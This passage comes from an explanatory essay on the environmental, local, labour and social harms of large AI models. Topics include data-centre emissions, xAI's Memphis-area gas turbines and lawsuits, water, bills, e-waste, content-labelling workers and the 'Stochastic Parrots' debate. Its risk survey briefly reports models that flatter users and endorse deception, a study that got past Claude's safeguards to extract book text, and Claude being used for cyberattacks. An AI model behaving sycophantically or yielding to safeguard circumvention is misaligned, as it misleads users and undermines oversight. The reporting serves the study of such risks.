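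Dividing training emissions by the number of users doesn't reduce them. If a chatbot's audience doubles, its training emissions per user halve, but its total emissions rise because more people are using it.

Per-person figures can also make a large source of emissions look harmless, or a small one look large, depending on what is counted. Dividing the 25.7 million tonnes in the Harvard study by the American population of about 340 million gives 76 kg each, more than the emissions from making an iPhone 16. That isn't a fair measure of chatbots, since the data centres do many other jobs and serve people abroad. But it shows that one training run can have a negligible footprint while the industry has a substantial one. Masley, whose post is about individual models, accepts much of this and acknowledges forecasts that all AI training together could reach whole percentage points of American electricity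 use within a few years.

### The case that AI is becoming a major polluter

In the briefing *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, Joshi (2026) looks at the industry instead of single models. Joshi argues that AI may already emit more over its full life cycle than all international aviation, and that on present trends it will soon far exceed both aviation and shipping. If the boom continues unregulated, AI data centres would emit more in 2035 alone than electric vehicles are expected to save over the previous ten years.

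Joshi's claim about the present is hard to reconcile with other estimates. International aviation emits roughly half a billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which is harshly critical of American cloud companies, puts emissions from the world's data centres at no less than 170 million tonnes in 2025, and AI accounts for only some of that. For the claim to be right, the true figure would have to be several times this minimum, or the emissions from making chips and buildings would have to be very large.

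Joshi has stronger evidence about how companies are powering their new data centres. Among selected major projects in the United States, 70 percent of the power that developers are procuring comes from fossil fuels and only 15 percent from renewables. Fossil-fuelled plants made up 26 percent of the generating capacity waiting to connect to the American grid in August 2024 and 51 percent two years later. Many projects in such queues never get built, so the queue figures are better evidence of what developers want to build than of how much fossil fuel they will burn.

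Orders for equipment are stronger evidence. Joshi reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in November 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which would emit about 6 million tonnes of CO2e a year. At Epoch AI's carbon intensity for gas, the generators would have to run at full power about 80 percent of the time to emit that much, which is plausible for a data centre that runs day and night. Those annual emissions would equal the emissions from 39 training runs the size of Grok 4. A single purchase of generators can therefore lead to far more emissions than training any one model, although Joshi's figure covers everything the data centres would do with the power, including answering customers.

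### What the projections assume

Forecasts for the 2030s are sensitive to the assumed growth rate because differences compound. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25 percent a year. If that rate continued until 2035, electricity use would reach nine times its 2025 level. At the 50 percent growth recorded in 2025, it would reach 58 times that level. The assumed growth rate alone therefore makes a sixfold difference to the forecast for electricity use, and emissions forecasts also depend on the assumed carbon intensity.

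The IEA expects growth to slow, partly because of supply-chain bottlenecks. Its forecast for all data centres implies growth of about 14 percent a year, down from 17 percent in 2025. A projection that extends a recent trend assumes that companies will keep finding enough chips, grid connections and money. Epoch AI doubts that they can, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

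Emissions also depend on the carbon intensity of the electricity. In one Öko-Institut growth scenario, data-centre emissions reach 529 million tonnes. If data centres used the 950 TWh that the IEA expects in 2030, generating each kilowatt-hour would have to emit 557 grams, more than Epoch AI assumes for electricity from gas. Emissions that high would require either much more electricity than the IEA projects or a good deal of coal.

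Optimistic projections can be just as unreliable. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* reports that the British government raised its projected carbon footprint for AI data centres about a hundredfold to correct a miscalculation. Critics argued that the corrected figures might still be far too low. A Cornell-led team projected in 2025 that AI servers in the United States would add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by the end of the decade. *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom* (Marshall, 2025) compares this to adding 5 to 10 million cars to the road. Joshi's briefing estimates that Anthropic's planned data centres alone could emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year, close to the low end of the Cornell range for the whole country. Either Joshi's estimate is too high or the industry's plans have grown beyond what the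 Cornell team projected within a year.

### Whether a small share excuses a growing source

The 403 American data centres emit about half a percent of the country's CO2, going by the national total that Guidi and colleagues use. Someone who wants to cut emissions quickly could reasonably look elsewhere first, because closing all of these data centres would remove only that half percent and would badly hurt the people and businesses that depend on them. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whatever its source, so it makes sense to start where cuts are cheapest.

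But a small share isn't a reason to ignore a source, because almost any total can be divided into parts that each look negligible. The same data centres emit about as much as Denmark, and few people would excuse Denmark from cutting its emissions because they are small. A gas plant that a company builds for a data centre in 2026 may also operate for decades, so decisions made while the share is small partly determine emissions when it is much larger.

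Some growth in electricity use is good for the climate, as when electric cars and heat pumps replace petrol and heating fuel. Most data-centre growth doesn't directly replace a dirtier activity, so its emissions can be justified only by what people gain from the computing or by emissions that AI might help cut elsewhere.

At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, Simon Stiell, the United Nations climate chief, said, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," WGAU reported. He was speaking at the launch of a voluntary pledge for companies and countries to run data centres on clean power and disclose more about their energy, water and emissions. His objection is sound even if the savings turn out to be real, because an AI system that helps to cut emissions would help just as much if it ran on clean electricity. Dominici found that electricity in Wyoming was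 more than twice as carbon-intensive as in Oregon, so companies can cut emissions substantially by choosing where to build and what power to buy, without reducing computing.

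## Burdens on people near data centres and along the supply chain

Unlike carbon dioxide, the other pollutants in turbine exhaust mostly harm people downwind, so a national average understates the harm to those people. A consultancy modelled the health damage from one gas plant that xAI planned near Memphis at $30 to $44 million a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). Spread over all Americans, that is 9 to 13 cents each. If it all fell on the roughly one million people in the Memphis area, it would average about $30 to $44 each, and those closest to the plant would bear more.

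### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in September 2024 in a former appliance factory in South Memphis, where the surrounding neighbourhoods are mostly Black and have long had heavy industry. Colossus 2, where the company now trains Grok, is also in Memphis, but its main power plant is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers, as Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes.

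xAI ran turbines at Colossus 1 before it applied for a permit. In early 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and a few months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, flew over the site and found 35 turbines. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*, but approved the 15 permanent ones that July.

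The same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines in Southaven would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI had 27 there by December 2025. The regulator counted 46 in May 2026 and 69 by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. It had not required xAI to give notice before adding more.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 US tons (1,540 tonnes) of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant in this area that could emit 250 tons needs a permit before construction and must use the best available pollution controls. According to the complaint, 14 of the turbines had catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The other 13, which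 made up 63 percent of the capacity, relied on water injection.

These figures estimate what the turbines could emit, and nobody has published measurements of their actual emissions. The plaintiffs' estimate has risen as turbines have been added, to more than 5,000 tons by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

### What happened to the air

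The best measurements come from xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and the results are mixed. Researchers at the University of Memphis entered xAI's reported emissions into a standard computer model of how pollution spreads. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, they report a modelled rise in fine particles of about 1 percent in two nearby neighbourhoods, where levels already exceeded the national limit. Satellite readings from before and after the opening showed no significant change in these particles.

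A University of Tennessee team also used satellite data, but measured nitrogen dioxide. In *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation for TIME, Chow (2025) reports that the average concentration rose by 3 percent, but peak levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the data centre and by 9 percent in Boxtown, the nearer of the two neighbourhoods in the Memphis study.

Both results could be right. Gas turbines emit far more nitrogen oxides than fine particles, so nitrogen dioxide is more likely to show a change. An average can also hide short spikes, which matter because high concentrations are more dangerous. But a comparison of before and after can't separate the turbines' effects from those of weather, traffic or other factories, and the Memphis model's accuracy depends on the emissions data the company supplied.

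Ground measurements add little evidence. The city hired a firm to test for ten pollutants at three places on two days in June 2025, and the firm found no dangerous levels. *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions* points out that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The Memphis researchers cite a two-day campaign that month, apparently the same one, as support for their model. The neighbourhoods closest to the site had no permanent monitors.

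None of this settles what is happening in Southaven, where the turbine fleet became much larger. One resident, Taylor Logsdon, put up three monitors and found that fine particles exceeded the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months. The monitors couldn't show how much came from the turbines. xAI says its own monitoring shows that local air is at least as clean as federal standards require, according to SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network. A year of public readings upwind and downwind of the plant would do much to settle the question.

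### Residents' complaints and officials' replies

Noise is easier to trace to the plant. An acoustics firm estimated that the plant's low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Logsdon told Scientific American that the noise keeps her children awake, and she has joined a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* (2026) reports that the mayor advised homeowners to "consider selling". Logsdon doubts her family could afford to move.

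The NAACP also objects to where the pollution falls. About 39 percent of Southaven's residents and more than half of neighbouring Horn Lake's are Black. The American Lung Association already gives failing grades for ozone to both Southaven's county and the one that includes Memphis. Members told the NAACP's lawyers that they spend less time outdoors and invite relatives with poor health less often.

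State and local officials mostly defend the project. Mississippi's governor calls the $20 billion expansion the largest private investment in the state's history, and Southaven's mayor expects more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, county and schools. Memphis has reserved a quarter of the property tax from xAI's sites, up to $100 million, for projects in nearby areas. These benefits are real, but residents who lose sleep next to the site gain only about as much from school funding as people who live ten miles away.

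xAI has promised sound walls, silencers and better emission controls. In a statement that Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, quotes, it says it cares "deeply about being good neighbors" and is replacing the trailers with a permitted plant of 41 permanent turbines. More than 300 people attended the public hearing on that plant, and every speaker opposed it. The NAACP and two local groups have appealed against the permit.

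### The legal position in late 2026

On 30 July 2026 the state and xAI agreed a schedule for retiring all 69 temporary turbines. Because the permanent plant has been delayed, the schedule lets 13 turbines run past the original 12-month limit, three of them by as much as five months. The newest can run until 14 July 2027. xAI had shut off 11 by late August. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained to the Memphis Flyer that the state and xAI had negotiated in secret, without including the residents who breathe the exhaust.

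The federal government sided with xAI in the NAACP's lawsuit. The Justice Department argued that closing the power source would threaten national security, and a Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) explains that on 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to let it end the suit on its own authority. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed its own claim against the NAACP.

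On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that the regulator's contrary view did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The ruling rejects the exemption xAI had relied on, so the company will find it harder to defend itself unless a higher court disagrees. Whether xAI broke the law is still undecided. The company has already asked the federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

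The court has not ordered xAI to stop running the turbines. It postponed an August hearing on the NAACP's request for such an order, according to the investor site Webull. If the case takes until the middle of 2027, the temporary turbines may be gone before it ends. The dispute would then be about penalties and what other companies can do.

The penalties may not deter much, because a company in a hurry could rationally pay them. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. Scientific American cites an estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 to $12 million a year per megawatt, so the first 495 megawatts in Southaven could support $5 to $6 billion in annual revenue. Even if the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum, a year's penalties would total $1.2 billion.

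### How much of the Memphis burden comes from training

xAI built Colossus to train Grok, but training one model explains only a small part of the pollution. At full capacity, the 69 turbines could generate the 310 GWh that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's final run in about a week. xAI also sells computing power. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 of the chips at Colossus 1 and 2, which together hold more than 660,000, and it can use them to answer customers as well as to train. The neighbours would hear the same noise either way.

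Better rules could prevent much of the harm without reducing the number of chips. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 180 tons of fine particles a year. The proposed permit for the 41 permanent turbines, which have more than twice the capacity, allowed nearly 20 tons. That is a reduction of more than 95 percent per megawatt, although it compares a plaintiff's estimate with a legal limit. Some harm would remain, since the $30 to $44 million in modelled health damage is for the cleaner, permanent plant. The NAACP's lawyers commissioned that model, which includes the gases that turn into particles downwind.

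Building data centres farther from homes would deal with the noise. In Memphis, xAI could have avoided much of the local exhaust by waiting for a grid connection or a more efficient plant, though it would have lost time. The Memphis case is therefore a clearer argument for stricter permits than for smaller models, because a company that trained smaller models would probably use the same chips for other work.

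### The national cost of air pollution

Most data centres buy electricity from the grid, so their pollution comes from many power plants and is harder to see. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues estimated that air pollution linked to American data centres could cost the public more than $20 billion a year by 2030. They also estimated that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 could produce as much air pollution as 10,000 return car journeys between Los Angeles and New York. The cost per household in the worst-affected communities, which are often poor, could be 200 times that in the least affected.

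The $20 billion estimate comes from a US Environmental Protection Agency screening model. The model estimates how emissions change the air in each county, applies published links between pollution and illness, and puts a dollar value on the results. Early deaths make up most of the total, so it depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The $20 billion is an upper figure that assumes rapid growth in electricity demand. It is better evidence that health costs should be counted than of their exact size.

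The national total covers all data-centre work, and final training runs are a small part of it. Cleaner power would remove most of the damage without reducing computing. Siting helps too, since the same emissions do less harm where fewer people live downwind.

### Water in dry regions

Most of the water used in evaporative cooling doesn't return to the local supply. At the 1.8 litres per kWh assumed for Grok 4, a data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would use about 4.3 million litres a day on site. That may have little effect in a wet region, but in a desert town that relies on a shrinking aquifer, the data centre would compete with homes and farms for water.

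Closed-loop cooling avoids most of this by releasing the heat through something like a large radiator. Microsoft announced in *Sustainable by design* (2024) that a new closed-loop design would save more than 125 million litres a year at each data centre, and chose Phoenix, Arizona, as one of the first sites. But closed loops usually need more electricity, especially in hot weather. Suppose the extra is 10 percent and comes from a gas plant that uses 0.6 litres of water per kWh. The site would save 1.8 litres per kWh and the power plant would use an extra 0.06, so nearly all the water saving would remain, but carbon emissions would rise by 10 percent.

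Training and everyday use need the same cooling, so rules on cooling or siting could remove most local water stress from both, but the rules have to be binding. xAI promised Memphis a plant to supply its cooling systems with recycled wastewater, then paused construction partway through, and the city never secured a binding agreement. A local water group says finishing the plant would cost another $100 million, less than three days of Anthropic's payments.

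### Household electricity bills

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills by making power scarce. In PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, generators bid in auctions to guarantee future supply. The grid's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction, an increase of 174 percent. Utilities pass much of that cost on to customers.

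Growing demand can also lower electricity prices, because a utility can spread the fixed cost of its lines and power stations over more kilowatt-hours. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted prices had generally fallen in the American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024.

These findings are compatible because new demand lowers electricity prices when a grid has spare capacity and raises them when the grid must expand quickly. The PJM increase also reached customers after the period that Wiser and colleagues studied. Past price falls are therefore weak evidence that prices will stay down in places where data centres are now being built faster than power stations.

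Training and inference both incur grid costs, though a training run can pause during peak demand if its operator agrees. Regulators can protect households by making large users pay for the lines and generators they need. In March 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary pledge with a similar aim, which xAI signed. But as Southaven shows, a company that brings its own turbines can spare other customers the cost of its power while still exposing neighbours to the exhaust.

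### Mining and electronic waste

Chips and servers need copper, gold and other metals, and making hardware causes nearly all of the metal depletion that Morand and colleagues attribute to training. Discarded equipment can poison people who burn it or strip it by hand to recover the metals. *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, a United Nations report, counted 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, only 22.3 percent of which was documented as collected and recycled.

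Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated in *E-waste Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that generative AI could add a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. Even the higher figure averages about half a million tonnes a year, under 1 percent of the world's electronic waste in 2022. Longer use, repair and recycling of equipment could cut this total by 16 to 86 percent.

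Servers often switch between training and inference, so their electronic waste can't be neatly attributed to either. Training may still have a particular effect, because competition to train the largest models encourages companies to replace chips before they fail. Recycling rules could protect the people who handle the waste, but they would do less about mining, since new chips still need some new metal. Of these burdens, mining is the most closely tied to how much hardware companies buy.

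### Workers who label and filter training material

Some of the harm to people occurs far from any data centre. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), Perrigo reported for TIME on workers in Nairobi who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI in late 2021 and early 2022. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to detect such material. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. They read graphic accounts of child abuse, torture and suicide, and all four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

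Their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, replied that workers could earn more than this and had access to counselling. Workers told Perrigo that the counselling was unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made it hard to attend. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support.

This burden comes from training, but its size doesn't depend closely on compute. A small model that needs thousands of hand-labelled examples of abuse could expose workers to as much disturbing material as a large one. Labour standards could remove much of the harm, and raising pay would have cost OpenAI little. Its contracts were worth about $200,000 at $12.50 an hour, or about 16,000 hours of work, so paying workers an extra $10 an hour would have cost about $160,000. Better pay would not make the material less disturbing, so workers would still need shorter shifts, proper psychological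 care and the right to refuse the worst of it.

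## Social risks raised about large language models

Some social harms come from the text a finished model produces and from how people use it, not from building the model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* did more than any other paper to connect these harms with model size. Bender and colleagues published it 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It collects other researchers' findings, without reporting new experiments, and argues from them that the field should stop treating ever larger models as the main route to progress.

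The paper became famous partly because Google asked one of its authors, Timnit Gebru, to withdraw it (Fortune, 2020), and she left the company soon afterwards. Google said she had offered to resign unless it met certain conditions, while many AI ethics researchers said the company had forced her out (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argues

Bender and colleagues argue that even training data drawn from the whole web does not represent everyone, because some groups drop out at every step. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, a 2019 model, by following links posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some groups off the big sites, and the smaller sites they move to attract fewer links, so crawlers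 are less likely to find them. When filtering one large dataset, its makers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also removed pages by and for gay and transgender people.

Nobody can say in detail what such a dataset contains. The paper calls this "documentation debt", which arises when a team collects more text than it can describe and the dataset grows too large for anyone to document afterwards. People harmed by the model then cannot trace the cause.

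The next claim is that models learn and repeat the prejudices in their data. Earlier studies had found that some models associated disability with negative words and that some wrote abusive text in response to harmless prompts. Subtler patterns matter too, such as "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men. Published model text can reinforce readers' stereotypes and end up in the next model's training data. Audits catch only some of this bias, because auditors have to know in advance which groups to check, and most audits start from the categories that American law protects.

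The title refers to the claim that language models don't understand language. People work out what a speaker means partly from what they know of the speaker's beliefs and intentions. A language model is trained only on the words, so Bender and colleagues describe it as a system that joins word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, and may trust a text that nobody is accountable for. In one example from the paper, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also warns that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts to make new recruits feel surrounded by people who agree.

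Bender and colleagues argue that the harms fall on people who benefit least. They ask whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The benefits have since spread further than they expected. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did better on a multiple-choice exam in Swahili and Welsh than its predecessor had in English. But GPT-4 still scored only 62 percent in Telugu, which has more than 80 million native speakers, compared with 85.5 percent in English.

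The final claim is that pursuing larger models draws effort away from other research. About 26 percent of papers sampled from three leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited one model, Google's BERT. Bender and colleagues doubted that this work was bringing the field closer to machines that understand language, because a model can pass a test of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. They wanted more work on methods that suit small, carefully chosen datasets and languages with little written text. The claim about diverted effort is hard to test, since nobody knows what researchers would otherwise have discovered.

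### What the paper recommends

Bender and colleagues want researchers to weigh a project's environmental impact and financial cost before starting it, and to count efficiency when they evaluate a model. They recommend that teams budget for choosing and documenting data, and collect only as much as that budget lets them document. Before building a system, teams should identify the people it might affect, including those who will never use it. They should also run a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to the causes.

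The paper also recommends putting less effort into leaderboard scores and more into finding out how models achieve them. It says that imitating human beings needs special care, and suggests building models so that software can detect the text they generate.

The paper does not call for a ban on large models. It discusses speech recognition, where better language models can improve captions for deaf people. It suggests first looking for other ways to improve the captions and, if large models prove essential, using them for captioning while limiting the harm from their other uses.

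### Criticism and replies

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of *Stochastic Parrots* but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. Small models can also learn from bad data, repeat slurs and be hard to explain, so warnings about size may mislead people into thinking small models are safe. Goldberg added that size is also a poor guide to how much computation a model needs, as mixture-of-experts models show.

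Gebru replied that "size" in the paper includes the size of the dataset. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset doesn't guarantee diversity or quality, not that it causes harm. This is a fair reading of the section on data. But Goldberg goes too far in saying that none of the paper's concerns is about model size, because the paper cites evidence that larger models leak more personal information. A reader of Goldberg's post added that larger models are harder to study, since many need several GPUs just to run.

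Goldberg also objected that the paper takes an unacknowledged political position. Someone could reasonably want a model to reflect language as people use it, including slurs, for instance to detect abuse or study old newspapers. Emily Bender replied on Twitter that web text doesn't represent natural language use. That weakens Goldberg's case for leaving scraped text as it is, but there are still good uses for a model that recognises offensive language. Goldberg later accepted that the passage might be meant as a list of hazards for users to consider, and did not object to that reading.

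Lissack (2021) was much harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, calling the paper advocacy presented as research. Lissack, a philosopher of science who had read a draft, complained that it listed harms without weighing benefits and ignored expected gains in efficiency. The published version does give benefits little space beyond the captioning example. Another of Goldberg's readers pointed out that papers that assume bigger is better rarely state that assumption either, and that nobody calls them one-sided.

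Lissack's strongest point is that whoever curates the data gains power over what a model can express, and that this power could become censorship. The list of 400 forbidden words, a crude form of curation, shows that this risk is real.

Downes, who writes a blog on learning technology, reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, objected that the draft left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The published paper does discuss methods for shrinking models and measuring their energy use, but it contains much less about reducing bias after pretraining, which has turned out to be very important.

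Other critics have objected to the parrot metaphor. Bender answers some of them in an interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). One objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before. She replies that "stochastic" means the output is random, within a learned probability distribution, so the parroting isn't word for word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joked that he was a stochastic parrot too. Bender answers that people always experience words together with their meaning, while a model gets only the words, and that the comparison belittles human beings.

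Her first reply is sound, but there is now strong evidence that training on sequences alone can produce something beyond the sequences. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Language models have also solved mathematics problems that were new to them. Whether this counts as understanding depends on how one defines the word.

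Most of the paper's warnings don't depend on that question. A capable model can still produce discriminatory output, leak an address or present an error as fact. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) criticise both people who use the metaphor to dismiss models and people who soften their criticism as models improve. They argue that both groups neglect who is harmed.

### A wider list of risks

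In December 2021 Weidinger and colleagues, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), sorted the risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, where a model reveals private or dangerous information
- misinformation, where a model gives false answers although the user means no harm
- malicious uses, such as propaganda
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as manipulation by a chatbot that seems human
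- economic and environmental harms, which *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset for testing safeguards, lists as "automation, access, and environmental harms".

A later version of the list distinguished observed risks from anticipated ones. As *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces it, the list classed stereotyping, privacy leaks and cheaper disinformation as observed, and manipulation through human-like conversation as anticipated.

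All six risks are plausibly connected to large models, but "large" can mean more data, more parameters or more capability, and each of these affects the risks differently.

### Risks that depend on the data

A bigger collection of web pages contains more private information. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited about 0.1 percent of a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. They found passports, credit cards and more than 800 job application documents, although the dataset's makers had tried to remove personal data.

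Private information in the data does the most harm if the model can reproduce it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after getting around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the team extracted nearly 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 percent. A phone number that appears on one web page would be much harder to extract than a famous book, which is copied and quoted in many places online.

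Larger models memorise more of the same training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave models the start of a passage from their training data and checked whether they continued it exactly. Across models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages completed by about 19 percentage points. Models were also far more likely to memorise text that appeared many times in the training data.

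The amount of training can matter more than the number of parameters. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 percent of the same novel well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time, compared with 4.4 percent for the first Llama model of similar size. Meta had trained the newer model on more than ten times as much text, which may have included more copies of the book.

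Adding different text has the opposite effect. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the dataset exceeds that capacity, the model memorises less of each item. A larger dataset therefore exposes more people to some risk but lowers the risk for a typical person whose details appear once. Developers can reduce the risk by deleting duplicates. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on text without duplicates produced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

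More data can also change a model's biases, though not in a consistent direction. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues compared 14 models that match images with words, some trained on 400 million images and others on 2 billion. Among the larger models, those trained on more data were 65 percent more likely to label a picture of a Black man as a criminal, but among the smaller models, they were 20 percent less likely. The study compared only one pair of datasets, and its models don't write text, so it is limited evidence about large language models.

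As for documentation debt, large datasets have become easier to search since 2021. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds matching phrases in trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. But this works only when a developer releases the data, and people find only what they think to search for.

### Risks that grow with capability

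Bender and colleagues foresaw malicious uses of language models, including propaganda, and a website with links to Russia has since used them for this purpose. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied the site before and after it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite news stories. With the models, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

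Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how far the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain moved when they discussed political issues with 19 language models. Each tenfold increase in training compute moved opinions about 1.6 percentage points further. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive. With this training, a model of 8 billion parameters did about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so limiting the size of models would do little to stop a determined propagandist. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

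Computer crime depends more directly on capability, because an attack fails if the model can't write working code. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, which a model from 2021 could not have done, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

The conversational harms that the later list classed as anticipated have also started to appear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received flattering advice about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing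 to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering model more. The experiments measured intentions over a short period, so they don't show how often relationships suffered.

People also trust fluent answers too readily, as Bender and colleagues predicted. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

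Sycophancy increases with size, at least in one family of models. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues found that it rose by about 20 percent between a model of 8 billion parameters and one of 62 billion, and by another 10 percent between 62 billion and 540 billion. A small amount of further training reduced it, so developers can make a model less sycophantic without making it smaller.

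Evidence on economic harm is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. But in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Companies can replace workers only with models that do the work well enough, so the risk to jobs should grow as models improve.

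Smaller training runs soon match these capabilities, because algorithms keep improving. At the two- to sixfold yearly gain mentioned earlier, matching a model after three years would take between an eighth and roughly a two-hundredth of the original compute. New risks of this kind first arise from large training runs, but people with far smaller budgets can later build models that pose the same risks.

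### Risks that small models share or have worse

Discrimination has appeared in both small and large models. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned an apparent race and sex to the applicants in about 361,000 job applications, then had five commercial and open-weight models score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. If an employer hired everyone above a fixed score, these gaps would change the hiring chances of otherwise similar applicants by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

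The lower scores for Black men fit the claim that models repeat prejudices found on the web. The higher scores for women are harder to explain that way and may come from post-training meant to correct a bias.

A model's size affects the kind of bias it shows. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 200 tests, found that social bias usually increased with model size when a question was ambiguous, but that careful prompting could reduce it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models for covert prejudice by giving them the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and were more likely to sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. Larger models expressed less open racism but more covert racism, so a simple check for offensive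 language could make them look fairer than they are.

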